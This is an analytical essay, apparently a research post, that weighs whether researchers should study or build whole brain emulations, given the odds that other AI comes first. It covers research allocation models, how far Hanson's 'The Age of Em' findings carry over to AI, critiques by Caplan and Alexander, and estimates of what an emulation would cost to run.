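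We also can't check whether these forecasters are calibrated. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on the days she gives a 30 per cent chance, but there will be only one first human-level machine. If it turns out to be de novo AI, people will probably say that emulation never had a chance, even though we would expect the same result if emulation had a 3 per cent chance. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about a 1 per cent chance of AI arriving soon, and suspects that fear of looking silly afterwards discourages researchers from working on such scenarios.

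This suggests that the forecasts are right to favour de novo AI over emulation but probably overstate the odds. The range of 10 to 1 to 100 to 1 already allows for a long stall in AI that most forecasters on Metaculus seem to consider very unlikely, so it would be a mistake to correct for this again. Someone who can't decide between the two ends of that range should average the probabilities of emulation, 9.1 and 1.0 per cent, which gives about 5 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1. That is noticeably better for emulation than 32 to 1, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, because most of the average comes from the higher probability. With logarithmic returns, about 25 of 505 researchers should then study emulation, instead of the 15 implied by odds of 32 to 1.

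### Finding out the odds first

The planner could spend some effort on improving doubtful estimates instead of correcting them. Sandberg also modelled a planner who first spreads part of her budget evenly over 100 scenarios to learn how likely each one is. The more she spends on this, the smaller the errors in her estimates. She then divides the rest of the budget according to what she has learned.

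He found learning the odds "surprisingly inefficient". If the odds are easy to learn, she should put a modest effort into learning them, and the easier they are, the less effort she needs. If they are hard to learn, she does best to skip learning them and divide her effort evenly among the scenarios. His formula for this step doesn't follow from his 4β fit, so the exact amounts aren't reliable. But the general result makes sense, since learning the odds takes effort away from studying the scenarios, and the most she can gain from it is the difference between an even split and the best one.

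With two scenarios, perfect knowledge raises the average only from 0.71 to 0.81, so the planner shouldn't spend more than about a quarter of her budget on it. With 100 scenarios, it is worth more than Sandberg's remarks suggest. It raises the average from 0.10 to 0.14, as much as doubling the budget would, but she has to learn about all 100 scenarios to get it.

We can roughly estimate the value of knowing the odds of emulation more precisely. Suppose the 505 researchers think that odds of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 against emulation are equally likely, and could learn which is right. With logarithmic returns, they would assign 46 people to emulation in the first case and 5 in the second, instead of 25 in both. The gain is worth about as much as ten extra researchers. A good survey would remove only part of the doubt, but it would still be worth having because it costs far less than ten salaries.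 Ten years of work on the odds by a large team would cost more than the answer is worth.

### Planners who refuse to give odds

Many professional scenario planners would object to this exercise, because they don't assign probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the dispute to the 1950s, when Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start. Kahn wanted to show the US Air Force how many ways events could go, so he didn't need probabilities. Two company planners took up his method. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric described four futures for the American consumer market and gave them intuitive probabilities, while Pierre Wack's team at Shell described two futures for oil without giving any. Shell's scenarios became famous, Wilson later stopped using probabilities, and most planners since have followed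 Wack.

Wack thought that Shell's managers were addicted to statistical forecasts, and he feared that assigning a probability to a scenario would turn it into another forecast. A colleague remembered him calling such calculations "an enemy to thinking". His successors added that the least likely scenario may be the most dangerous, and that a team can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. They advised managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each.

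Planners at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, took the other side. They listed up to 24 trends that might affect a question, gave each possible outcome a starting probability, and had experts judge how each outcome would change the chances of the others. A computer program then grouped the outcomes into scenarios and counted how often each one came up. Millett, who worked on these projects for years, argues that managers never treat scenarios equally. He says they drift towards the ones they like, and that having to state a probability exposes this preference. He recommends probabilities for organisations with the time and inclination to use them, and stories for the rest. He bases this on more than 100 of his own projects, most of which used the kind of software he helped to develop, and does not compare how the two kinds of client fared.

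Wack's rule works better for a company than for a field of research. Shell's managers could look for one strategy that would hold up in both of their scenarios, but someone choosing what to study for the next five years can't prepare for everything. Treating all scenarios as equally likely also makes the division of effort depend on how the list is drawn up. If the list has two entries, emulation and de novo AI, emulation gets half of the effort. If de novo AI is divided into language models, brain-like designs and methods nobody has thought of yet, emulation gets a quarter. A planner who picks two scenarios out of thousands has also treated the rest as very unlikely, even if she never assigns probabilities.

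According to *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on how other professions handle risk, the best current practice in finance also mostly ignores how likely a danger is. Managers assume any of the risks could happen, then compare how much damage each would do and how exposed the firm is to it. This could help people choose between problems within the emulation scenario, such as whether courts or labour markets are less ready for copied minds. Because it largely leaves out likelihood, it doesn't tell them whether to study emulation or an alien invasion, for which we are even less ready.

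In his blog post *Rah Simple Scenarios*, Hanson recommends choosing a baseline scenario partly because it is easy to analyse, even if it isn't the most probable. For example, a major war within a century may be likely, but a planner who starts from a peaceful century can add a war between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan, and see what each one changes. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost first, where they probably aren't, because it's a good place to start mapping the area. A commenter objected that the real danger lies in futures missing from the list of scenarios.

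The lamppost argument gives us a reason to study emulation whatever its odds, as long as we can get from a world of ems to more likely worlds by changing a few assumptions. But studying a scenario closely can also make us overestimate its odds. In his review of *The Age of Em*, Sandberg mentions a standard criticism of scenarios, that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. Someone who reads Hanson's whole book may come away thinking his scenario more probable, even though the book gives little new evidence about which technology will come first.

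### Studying emulation now or later

A funder who is unsure of the odds could wait until it's clearer whether AI has stalled. Hanson himself argued for waiting on AI risk in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He said that people usually learn to control a technology by seeing in detail how it works, and that money invested now will pay for far more analysis later. Both points seem to apply at least as well to ems, since we know even less about how they would work.

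In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing what a distant danger will look like and what would help, which makes early work more likely to be misdirected. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Money invested at a few per cent a year would also pay for twice as much work after two or three decades. But he also lists work that is best done early, including choosing a direction, training people and attracting others to the subject. Some research also has to be done in stages, and adding more people at the last minute doesn't speed it up much.

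Cotton-Barratt built a model of these considerations to show when a less likely scenario deserves attention first. He compared work for an early world, in which AI comes within 20 years, with work for a later world, in which it comes in the 50 years after that. With logarithmic returns, the comparison depends on three ratios: how likely each world is, how well aimed today's work would be, and how much work each problem will receive in total before it has to be solved. The median guesses at his institute were that the early world was 0.22 times as likely, that work on it was 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later problem would get ten times as much work. Multiplying these makes work on the early world 3.3 times as valuable, even though that world is less likely. In a second version, where work done now attracts more work later, work on the later world was 1.5 times as valuable. Some of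 these ratios rest on five people's guesses, which ranged from 1.4 to 30 for the total amount of work. Cotton-Barratt still concluded that, other things being equal, researchers should favour risks that might come early. He thought the two versions together weakly supported more work on the early world, but also suggested that neither kind of work was hugely better.

The first version doesn't support Hanson, because it favours an unlikely scenario that comes early, before many people have worked on it, and emulation would come late. For emulation to come first, AI has to stay short of AGI into the 2060s, which leaves other people some 40 years to study ems. If five people do so throughout, the total will reach about 290 person-years, including the 90 or so already done. If AGI instead arrives in ten years, the total for people in AI safety outside technical research, who now number 500, will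 be about 6,200. That is 21 times as much, which isn't enough to make up for odds of 32 to 1. The true ratio would probably be lower still, since a long stall in AI would surely lead more people to study the alternatives. Today's work on ems is also likely to be less well targeted than work on AI systems that people can already use.

If the only reason to study ems is that they might come first, a funder can reasonably wait. If she puts her money aside until 2045 and AGI has arrived by then, she still has the money. If AI has stalled, she has about twice as much to spend, a better idea of what brain scans can do, and perhaps 20 years left to use both. By waiting, she gives up some growth in the field, but the field hasn't grown much in the decade since Hanson's book, so the loss may be small.

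Waiting looks much worse if AGI comes first and then builds ems quickly. By djbinder's rough estimate, that could take as little as 7 to 20 months, which is too short to recruit a research group, publish its findings and have critics test them. AGI could presumably do much of the analysis itself, and better than a human economist, but it would have more trouble speeding up a parliament or the negotiation of a treaty. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems will arrive before there is a trustworthy superintelligence to help with them, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are possible only if people start on them beforehand. By this argument, researchers should now study the questions about ems that people will have to settle among themselves, such as who may copy a person and whether a copy can own property, and leave estimates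 of em wages for later.

For everything else, a few people keeping watch may be enough. Hanson told AI Impacts that even when it's too early to work on a problem, somebody should be asking whether the time has come, and that asking this sensibly requires working on the problem a little. He suggested a tracking system for AI that people could use to decide when to start. People could also track emulation, watching for a simulated worm that learns as a real one does, a complete scan of a mouse brain, or several years without progress in AI. Any of these would probably give decades of warning that ems might come first, but they wouldn't give much warning of ems built by AGI, because AGI could take the remaining steps within a couple of years.

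## What the study of emulations is worth if other AI comes first

Research on emulation has some value even if other AI comes first, although so far we have counted it as worthless in that case. Companies could copy ems and other AI systems cheaply, and some of Hanson's conclusions about ems follow from that alone. A study's carry-over is the share of its value that remains if a different scenario happens. If the carry-over from emulation to de novo AI is large, Hanson's critics could be right about which technology will come first and still be wrong to say that he studied the wrong one.

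### Why copying drives down wages

The central economic result in *The Age of Em* is that wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Slate Star Codex explains this with a company that needs a thousand programmers. Today it has to find a thousand people, but if it could copy minds, it would need only one excellent programmer willing to be copied.

Suppose an em programmer does work worth $60 an hour and runs on a computer that costs $5 an hour. Anyone who rents another computer and runs another copy of her gains $55 an hour, so people keep making copies. Employers soon have all the programmers they would pay $60 for, and they offer less for the next one. Copying stays profitable until pay falls close to $5, and an em who holds out for $20 loses the job to a copy of someone who will take $6.

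Pay falls to the cost of running a copy only if copies are cheap and do the job well, and their suppliers compete. If one firm owned the only good programmer, it could make fewer copies and keep the price at $30. If chips were scarce, people who wanted to run copies would bid up the price of computers, perhaps to $40 an hour. Pay would still fall to the cost of running a copy, but the owners of the chips would collect most of the money.

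Pay also has to stay somewhat above the running cost. If a developer spends $1 billion to create the first copy and sells a billion hours of work, she has to earn an extra dollar an hour to recover it. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether Hanson meant wages 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. A commenter, apparently Hanson, replied with a guess that 10 per cent would be typical.

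None of these steps requires a human brain. If we replace the em with an AI system that programs equally well, people will keep starting copies for the same reason and stop at the same point. The AI version needs one fewer assumption, because nobody has to find a person who will agree to be copied and work for little. The main difference is that an em might receive a wage and rent her own computer, while the owner of an AI system keeps whatever it earns. Either way, a human programmer can't charge much more than the cost of the copies that could replace her.

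### Which findings need a human mind

Hanson's forecast of economic growth doesn't depend on emulating human brains either. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he thought an em economy might double every month. He reasoned that if factories can make workers as well as machines, the economy can grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. He estimated that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain. In his review on aleph.se, Sandberg calls copyable labour "economic plutonium" and says the argument seems to hold for both ems and AI.

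Hanson's forecast that ems will be more religious and conservative depends on their responding to poverty and social pressure as people do. It also depends on his theory of history. He told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he thinks farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people behave in ways that did not come naturally to foragers. On his account, people who grew rich over the past few centuries could resist these pressures, so their values drifted back towards those of foragers. If em wages fall close to subsistence, the old pressures should work again. This argument gives no reason to expect language models to become devout, even if they cost very little to run.

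Some of Hanson's findings about ems carry over to other AI, but for different reasons. Ems would get tired, so a hospital could let one em surgeon sleep well, save a copy of her, and start every shift from that copy. AI systems don't need sleep, but a company might still want to start many workers from one saved state in which they have already learned the job.

| Finding in *The Age of Em* | What it needs | If de novo AI comes first |
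|---|---|---|
| Pay falls close to the cost of running a copy | Cheap copying and competition | Survives |
| The economy doubles every month or so | Factories that can make workers, and few bottlenecks | Survives, if it was right for ems |
| Firms copy their best teams whole and displace their rivals | Cheap copying and competition | Survives |
| Biological humans can't earn wages and live on investments | Copies that do nearly every job, and secure property rights | Survives |
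| Most work happens in a few huge, dense cities | Fast minds that lose time when messages travel far | Survives in part |
| Copies of one person form clans that share money and legal liability | Copies that trust each other and have legal rights | Survives in part |
| Workers retire by running very slowly on their savings | Minds that own savings and want to go on living | Mostly fails |
| Workers spend about a tenth of the working day on breaks | Human fatigue | Fails |
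| Most workers are near the peak age for their job | Human learning and ageing | Fails |
| Ems fall in love and worry about their relationships | Human emotions | Fails |
| Ems are more religious and conservative than people in rich countries | Human responses to poverty | Fails |

An early outline of the book, in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, has four chapters on each of physics, economics, organisation and sociology. If other AI comes first, most of the economics should still apply, along with parts of the physics and organisation, but little of the sociology. The parts that still apply might make up a third or even half of the book.

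The share of the *value* that survives is probably much smaller, because a finding is worth little to people who already have it. AI researchers can work out the effect of cheap copying on wages without studying ems. Hanson wrote a working paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", in 2001, fifteen years before the book came out.

### How much carry-over Hanson's own claim needs

Hanson claimed that the book would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent regardless. We can use these figures to work out how much carry-over he needed.

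If his assumptions had a one-in-three chance of holding, the book could be useless in every other future and still inform 10 per cent of situations overall, because it would inform 30 per cent of them in an em future. If the chance is only 3 per cent, the Metaculus figure, em futures contribute just 0.9 percentage points. To reach 10 per cent, the book must then usefully inform about 9.4 per cent of situations in the other futures, which means nearly a third of its usefulness must carry over to them. With a 10 per cent chance of emulation coming first, about a quarter must still carry over. If only 5 per cent does, then at the Metaculus odds the book informs about 2.4 per cent of situations overall.

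The 30 per cent figure is also hard to check, but Alexander offers a rough comparison. Hanson says that John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 described the world a century later, did a good job of this kind of forecasting. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions (29 per cent) to be even somewhat correct. Watkins expected cameras that could send pictures across the world, but also strawberries the size of apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q. Since Hanson picked him as a success, most detailed forecasts presumably do worse. But a wrong forecast can still be useful if it makes people ask a good question early. So 30 per cent looks optimistic but possible, while the overall figure of 10 per cent now depends on a large carry-over.

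### Caplan's five random pages

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason, accepted the technology for the sake of argument and still thought most of the book wrong. Hanson expects employers to copy only the few hundred people who make the best workers. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble and obedient workaholics with little personal life. In a short verdict on the website Econlib (2016), he called talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly". His longer review there argued that, because employers would choose such people, Hanson greatly exaggerates the difference between a world of ems and a world of other AI.

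Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have varied greatly in how hard they work while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates with threats of pain. Caplan told Hanson that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, and that fear can work well on people who can't, such as Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson also replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would have volunteered because they expected decent treatment, or somebody would have killed them to make the copies.

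Hanson's argument seems stronger for the first ems, since one example from a weapons programme is weak evidence about most jobs. But he relies heavily on how productive people behave now. Employers who could copy a worker thousands of times could also test thousands of small changes to the copies, and after enough rounds the resulting workers might not resemble any productive person today.

Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and reviewed them in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It. He had expected at least 90 per cent of the details to be wrong, and lowered his estimate to 80. Hanson did his own count of the verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias. Of 23 quotations, he set aside four because Caplan had misread two, disputed only a word in another and said he couldn't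 judge the last. Caplan had accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, or 63 per cent. Hanson said that six of the rejections came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots, and that without those the figure would be 31 per cent.

That last number favours the book, because it counts all six disputed claims as correct. If we leave them out, Caplan rejected six of 13 claims, or 46 per cent. He accepted three of the other seven with only the comment "Very vague, but ok". If we leave out those three but put the six disputed claims back, he rejected 12 of 16, or 75 per cent. With so few claims, another five pages could easily have given a result 20 points higher or lower. We also can't learn what ems would really do from two economists' opinions.

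The check is more useful for showing which claims survive Caplan's doubts about human-like ems. He clearly accepted four:

- An em economy would be more competitive and grow faster (though he thought by only a few percentage points a year).
- Firms with productive teams could copy them and displace weaker rivals.
- Humans could keep substantial wealth, at least if ems were robot-like.
- Few humans could earn wages in competition with ems.

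All four depend on copying, competition or property rights, not on a human mind. The six claims that Caplan rejected because ems would be robot-like are about clans, identity and excuses for missing work. His division therefore largely matches the one between findings that apply to AI and those that do not.

If Caplan is right, emulation research has a higher carry-over, but only because it is worth less in an em world. Suppose the carry-over is 5 per cent, and half the value of Hanson's book in an em world came from the human details. If those details turn out to be wrong, the book is worth half as much in an em world and the same as before in an AI world, so the carry-over doubles to 10 per cent.

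Two of Caplan's objections apply to findings that carry over, so they count against the book whether ems or other AI comes first. He thought that even if ems arrived, the economy had at best a one-in-a-million chance of doubling every month, because planning rules, scarce materials and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth long before that. Hanson replied that growth had jumped more than fiftyfold twice before, with farming and then with industry, despite obstacles that must have looked just as fundamental. But both jumps took far longer than a month, so they don't show how quickly people can build power stations or settle lawsuits. Caplan may be much too confident, but he could still be right that Hanson's growth estimate is too high.

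Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their wealth. Ems might go through a hundred generations in one calendar year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson said he had offered only a "reasonable hope" for the year or two that the em era might last. Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation decides afresh, although a legal system that has lasted for fifty generations may be harder to overturn than a new one. But fast AI systems raise the same worry, and they might have less reason than ems to respect human law.

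### Alexander's inhuman ems

Alexander reached a similar view of ems through a different argument. Hanson allows that employers or ems could make small changes to an emulated mind, such as suppressing its interest in sex. Alexander thinks they would do so within minutes and then go much further. They could keep every worker permanently on the equivalent of a stimulant drug, without the physical side effects, and let bosses directly control the part of the brain that produces pleasure. He expects the results to be "effectively inhuman", with no interest in love.

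Alexander compares this with an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. In such an economy, a battery company replaces its staff with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Its customers are other automated companies, which use the batteries to haul materials to more automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but it no longer makes anything for anyone. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this and a world of heavily modified ems. He concludes that Hanson's interest in keeping his ems relatable made the book "fascinating, engaging, and probably wrong".

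In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended the usefulness of ordinary human traits. He argued that even well-motivated workers get more done when they take breaks, and that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems. Workers who build relationships often do better than those who only do the task in front of them, and love and sex can help people form and keep those relationships. He pointed out that Alexander, who then worked full-time as a psychiatrist and also wrote long essays, was just the kind of person an em economy would copy.

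Engineers who don't understand a brain can't safely remove parts of it, which is a good reason to expect early ems to keep most of their human traits. But designers of de novo AI don't start with a need for rest or a sex drive, so they never have to remove one. Even if Hanson is right about ems, this argument doesn't support extending his conclusion about human traits to de novo AI.

### Putting a number on carry-over

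Let p_em be the chance that emulation comes first, p_AI the chance that de novo AI does, and c the carry-over. The effective weight of a study of emulation is then:

p_em + c·p_AI

If emulation has a 1 per cent chance and the carry-over is 5 per cent, the weight is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 6 per cent. Carry-over makes the study look six times as valuable as the odds alone suggest, and 83 per cent of that value comes from worlds in which ems don't arrive first. The same calculation for other values gives:

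| Chance that emulation comes first | Weight if c is 5% | Part earned if AI comes first | Weight if c is 25% | Part earned if AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 83% | 26% | 96% |
| 3% | 8% | 62% | 27% | 89% |
| 10% | 15% | 31% | 33% | 69% |

With a carry-over of 25 per cent, the odds of emulation hardly matter, because even a reader who is certain that AI will come first should give the study of emulations a quarter of the weight of the study of AI.

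But Hanson recommended studying emulation because so few people do, and that advantage doesn't apply to the work's value in an AI-first world. In that world, an emulation researcher adds to the work of about 500 people who study AI directly. Suppose five people study emulation and returns are logarithmic, so that the next researcher's value is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. With a 1 per cent chance that emulation comes first and a 5 per cent carry-over to the AI-first world, a year of her work is worth 20 units for the em-first world and 1 unit for the AI-first world. A year spent studying AI directly is worth 19.8 units.

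Carry-over therefore provides about a twentieth of the value of her work, not 83 per cent. It raises the break-even odds for a hundredfold gap from 100:1 to about 105:1. A carry-over of 25 per cent would raise them to 133:1. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about how fast returns diminish.

The full 6 per cent weight is right only if the em researcher finds things that people who study AI would miss. She might, because she has to ask what happens when a worker can make a thousand copies of herself, give each a vote and then delete them. In doing so, she may notice a gap in the law that also matters for AI. But if her main aim is to learn about AI, she could usually learn more by studying it directly. With a carry-over of 5 per cent, she would have to be more than twenty times as productive when working on ems to learn more about AI that way.

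### Choosing a scenario because it is easier to analyse

A researcher might be somewhat more productive studying emulations than other AI, because we already know a great deal about people. Hanson could look up how long people work before they tire, at what age painters do their best work and how loyal shoppers are to brands, but there are no such facts to look up about an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

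He also deliberately simplified the problem. He told Fitch that he studied the settled em economy rather than the transition to it, and that he assumed competition with little regulation and ems that people could copy, erase and run fast or slow but change little otherwise. Where he didn't know why people do something today, such as swearing, he assumed ems would do it too.

Theorists in every field simplify like this, and it works well when the simplification doesn't affect the result. Someone who wants to know how cheap copying affects wages can start by assuming the workers are human, because dropping that assumption doesn't change the answer. An easy scenario can also be good practice. Sandberg thinks that a detailed scenario makes readers respond to the future as something real rather than a vague utopia or dystopia, and that researchers can look for the smallest change in the assumptions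 that would overturn the results.

Emulations are more predictable than de novo AI mostly because they have human psychology, but findings that rely on that psychology fail if de novo AI comes first. Findings about wages and growth still apply, but an economist can study these about as easily for AI as for emulations. Ease of analysis is therefore a good reason to study emulations for someone who cares about worlds that contain them, including those where AGI builds them later, but a weak reason for someone who mainly wants to understand AI.

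Language models complicate this a little, because their developers trained them on human writing and they imitate many human habits. Some of what Hanson says about how copies of one person would cooperate might apply to copies of one model. But researchers can test that on the models themselves.

### Hanson's project on ordinary software

Hanson did try to apply his method to de novo AI, in a project on steadily accumulating software that he proposed to Open Philanthropy. *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) describes the three-year grant that Open Philanthropy gave the university for the work in June 2016. With a later addition, the grant came to $277,435. Hanson planned to assume that no single company or government was in control. In the first year he would collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt. He would then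 apply them to software that could do nearly any job, and write up the results, ideally as a book.

Hanson's proposal gives one reason to expect more from studying de novo AI than from studying ems. A partial emulation can't do anyone's job, so ems would arrive abruptly, and he had found that transition hard to forecast. Software that can do part of a job is already worth money, so the transition to de novo AI should be more gradual and easier to study.

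Open Philanthropy's main worry was that advanced AI might be quite unlike other software, which would make the scenario foreseeably very unlikely. It thought the risk worth taking, partly because others could copy the method. Hanson gave a similar defence in *AI As Software Grant*, arguing that even if future software did differ from past software, economists would have a more exact vocabulary for saying how. He invited readers to describe the differences they expected in terms a software engineer or economist would understand.

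Hanson doesn't appear to have published the book. In September 2019, a few months after the three years ended, he was still telling AI Impacts that intelligence consists mostly of many specialised tools. That December, Scholl and Hanson (2019) reported on a related question in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, though it is unclear whether the grant paid for the work. They analysed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Twenty-five ordinary features of jobs, such as whether a machine sets the pace and how often the worker repeats a task, predicted more than half of the variation in automation. Two measures that other researchers had designed to identify jobs at risk added little to the prediction. The same features predicted automation throughout the 20 years. Hanson complained in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming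 Bias, that the paper had received no media attention.

The study's data on automation stop just before language models became useful. Language models also fit Hanson's scenario poorly, because their developers train a single system to translate, write programs and answer legal questions instead of building a separate tool for each. He was right that several competing companies would develop AI, so any results about competition would still apply. Although this project was about de novo AI, it too could be useful only if its results carried over to a different scenario, because "AI comes first" covers many possible futures and a researcher can pick the wrong one.

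Others have since applied the economics of copying directly to AI. In "We Won't Be Missed" (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages in his model move towards the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a worker does, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Hanson's wage result for ems is similar. In "What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like" (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers as good as its best people. Alexander used almost the same example to explain ems nine years earlier.

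Work like this makes Hanson's book more valuable as an early source of ideas, but it also means that a new study of ems is likely to teach us less about other AI. Economists can now get the results on wages and growth from models of AI. The questions left for em researchers are mostly about minds that were once people, such as whether a copy inherits its original's debts or marriage, and those matter much less if nobody ever scans a brain.

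## Whether to build emulation technology as well as study it

A programme to build emulations, unlike a study of them, is an attempt to change the odds. Suppose it raises the chance that emulation comes first by Δ*p*. If the future would be worth *V*(em) after emulation and *V*(AI) after de novo AI, the programme is worth

Δ*p* × (*V*(em) − *V*(AI))

minus any harm it does along the way. The formula doesn't include the odds themselves, only how far the programme can move them. For example, a programme might raise the chance from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent. If getting emulation first would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, the programme would cut the overall risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. But if getting emulation first would make the future worse, the programme would do harm by succeeding. A study of the same future would still be useful as a warning.

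Builders also have to spend a great deal on microscopes, trained staff and years of animal experiments before they know whether their approach works. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder doubts that such a small field could absorb a billion dollars quickly, and expects basically no useful effect from new money if AGI is less than five years away. Even finished work may be useless. A map of a mouse brain, for example, helps only if it records the right molecules, and nobody can know which those are until somebody understands how neurons behave. The first people who try to build emulations may therefore achieve very little, whereas Hanson, in his argument from diminishing returns, assumes that the first people to work on a neglected subject achieve the most.

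A book about ems is also unlikely to help anyone build an AI system, but research into how neurons compute might. Schons, who wants more emulation research, counts this as a benefit. He sees emulations as a tool for studying nature's solutions to computing problems, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". People who fear de novo AI see the same possibility as a reason not to fund the work.

### Minds that start with human values

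Most people who want emulations to come first think they would be safer than de novo AI. Designers of de novo AI face the alignment problem of making a system pursue what people want, and nobody knows how to specify values such as fairness or happiness for a machine. Eth argues that a copy of a decent person would already have these values. Psychologists and psychiatrists could check her for antisocial tendencies, and small copying errors might not matter, because brains tolerate small disturbances. Even a malicious emulation would be unlikely to take over the world immediately, since none of the billions of existing human-level minds has done so.

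djbinder is less confident that copying errors would be harmless. A brain can cope with losing many cells, but a mistake in the rules by which synapses learn would affect trillions of synapses at once. The copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances that no human has faced. djbinder also thinks that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested the model far more. That is a fair point about today's models, but seeing a model's internal states is not the same as understanding them.

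Some also hope that researchers could learn from emulations how to align other AI. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* presents emulation as a way to understand human nature better, which could make alignment possible. djbinder replies that researchers can already interview people and run experiments on them without killing them, and that language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing. A single emulation might also not be representative of humanity. If neuroscience reveals how people come to care about each other, researchers will probably learn this long before anyone completes an emulation.

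*Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some practical benefits of ems. Companies could have ems check the work of AI systems at every step, which would cost too much with biological people. Ems would also narrow the gap in power between people and AI. Companies would have less reason to develop AI quickly, because ems could do much of the work they want from it. Computer security would probably improve too, since hackers might kidnap the ems running on a computer.

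The post also gives several counter-arguments. An economy full of ems would grow faster, so spending on AI could rise even if its share of the economy fell. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, and AI's share would have to fall 4,000-fold to keep spending level. Ems would also need a lot of computer chips, and the factories that made them could supply AI developers too.

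Eth's hope that ems would be unusually ethical faces a similar difficulty. He expects people to choose ethical candidates for the first uploads, particularly if the public debates who should go first. But he concedes that in Hanson's world employers would choose whoever was most profitable. Hanson expects these ems to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people, which would help them build AI safely. They would also face fiercer competition, so their employers might skip expensive precautions.

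One commenter under the post would rather slow emulation down regardless of its effect on AI safety, because a sadist could make many copies of a mind and torture them. The author replied that the post is about when emulations should arrive, not whether they should. But timing affects this risk too, because builders who bring emulations sooner leave society less time to pass laws protecting them.

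### What an emulation would cost to run

Ems can supervise AI only if they are cheap and fast enough. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that ems might typically think about 1,000 times as fast as biological people. djbinder estimates that the first ems would think at most about five times as fast, and would cost far more than the people they copied. Claude, a language model, helped with the memo's writing and calculations, and djbinder credits it with the appendices, which contain most of the working. djbinder's estimates therefore deserve some suspicion, but readers can check the main steps.

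The calculation starts from a fairly detailed model that updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Running a human brain at normal speed takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. Nvidia's H100, a chip used in AI data centres, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of these operations a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory at each update takes longer than the arithmetic, which raises the number of chips to between 400,000 and a million.

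Most updates to synapses in the simulation are unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 per cent of the updates change nothing. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrived would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10 to 50, and storing the numbers less precisely would halve what remained. Simulating the slow changes by which a brain learns would roughly double the computing, which still leaves a large saving.

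The remaining limit is memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even idle ones. That takes about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs roughly 40,000 chips. djbinder estimates 10,000 to 40,000, but the lower figures assume that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain simulation. If the computer has to store the values involved in learning at full precision, it needs about 4.5 million gigabytes, or some 56,000 chips, which is above djbinder's range.

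At $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. With the middle estimate of 20,000 chips, an hour of its thought would cost $40,000 at normal speed and $8,000 at five times normal speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. Paying more wouldn't easily make the emulation faster, because each chip would need 11 microseconds to advance its roughly 4.3 million neurons by one step. At ten times normal speed, it would have only 10 microseconds per step, and it would also have to exchange signals with the other chips.

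These costs are a serious objection to using ems soon after AGI arrives, but they matter less if emulation comes first in the 2060s. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, an em would cost no more than the professional after 13 to 19 years. But cheaper chips would make AI cheaper too, and the 20,000 chips that run one em could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model. So employers would have little reason to hire even affordable ems unless the work needed a human mind or a law prohibited using AI.

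Emulation would be a useful hedge if governments halted AI development because they thought it too dangerous. It might still provide capable digital workers, some of whom could look for a safe way to build AI. But a single emulation needs as many chips as a large AI project. A treaty that limited data centres to a few thousand H100s would rule out emulations too, unless inspectors could tell the two uses apart. Anyone who wants emulation as a hedge should therefore also want governments to exempt it.

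### A second transition, and brain-like AI

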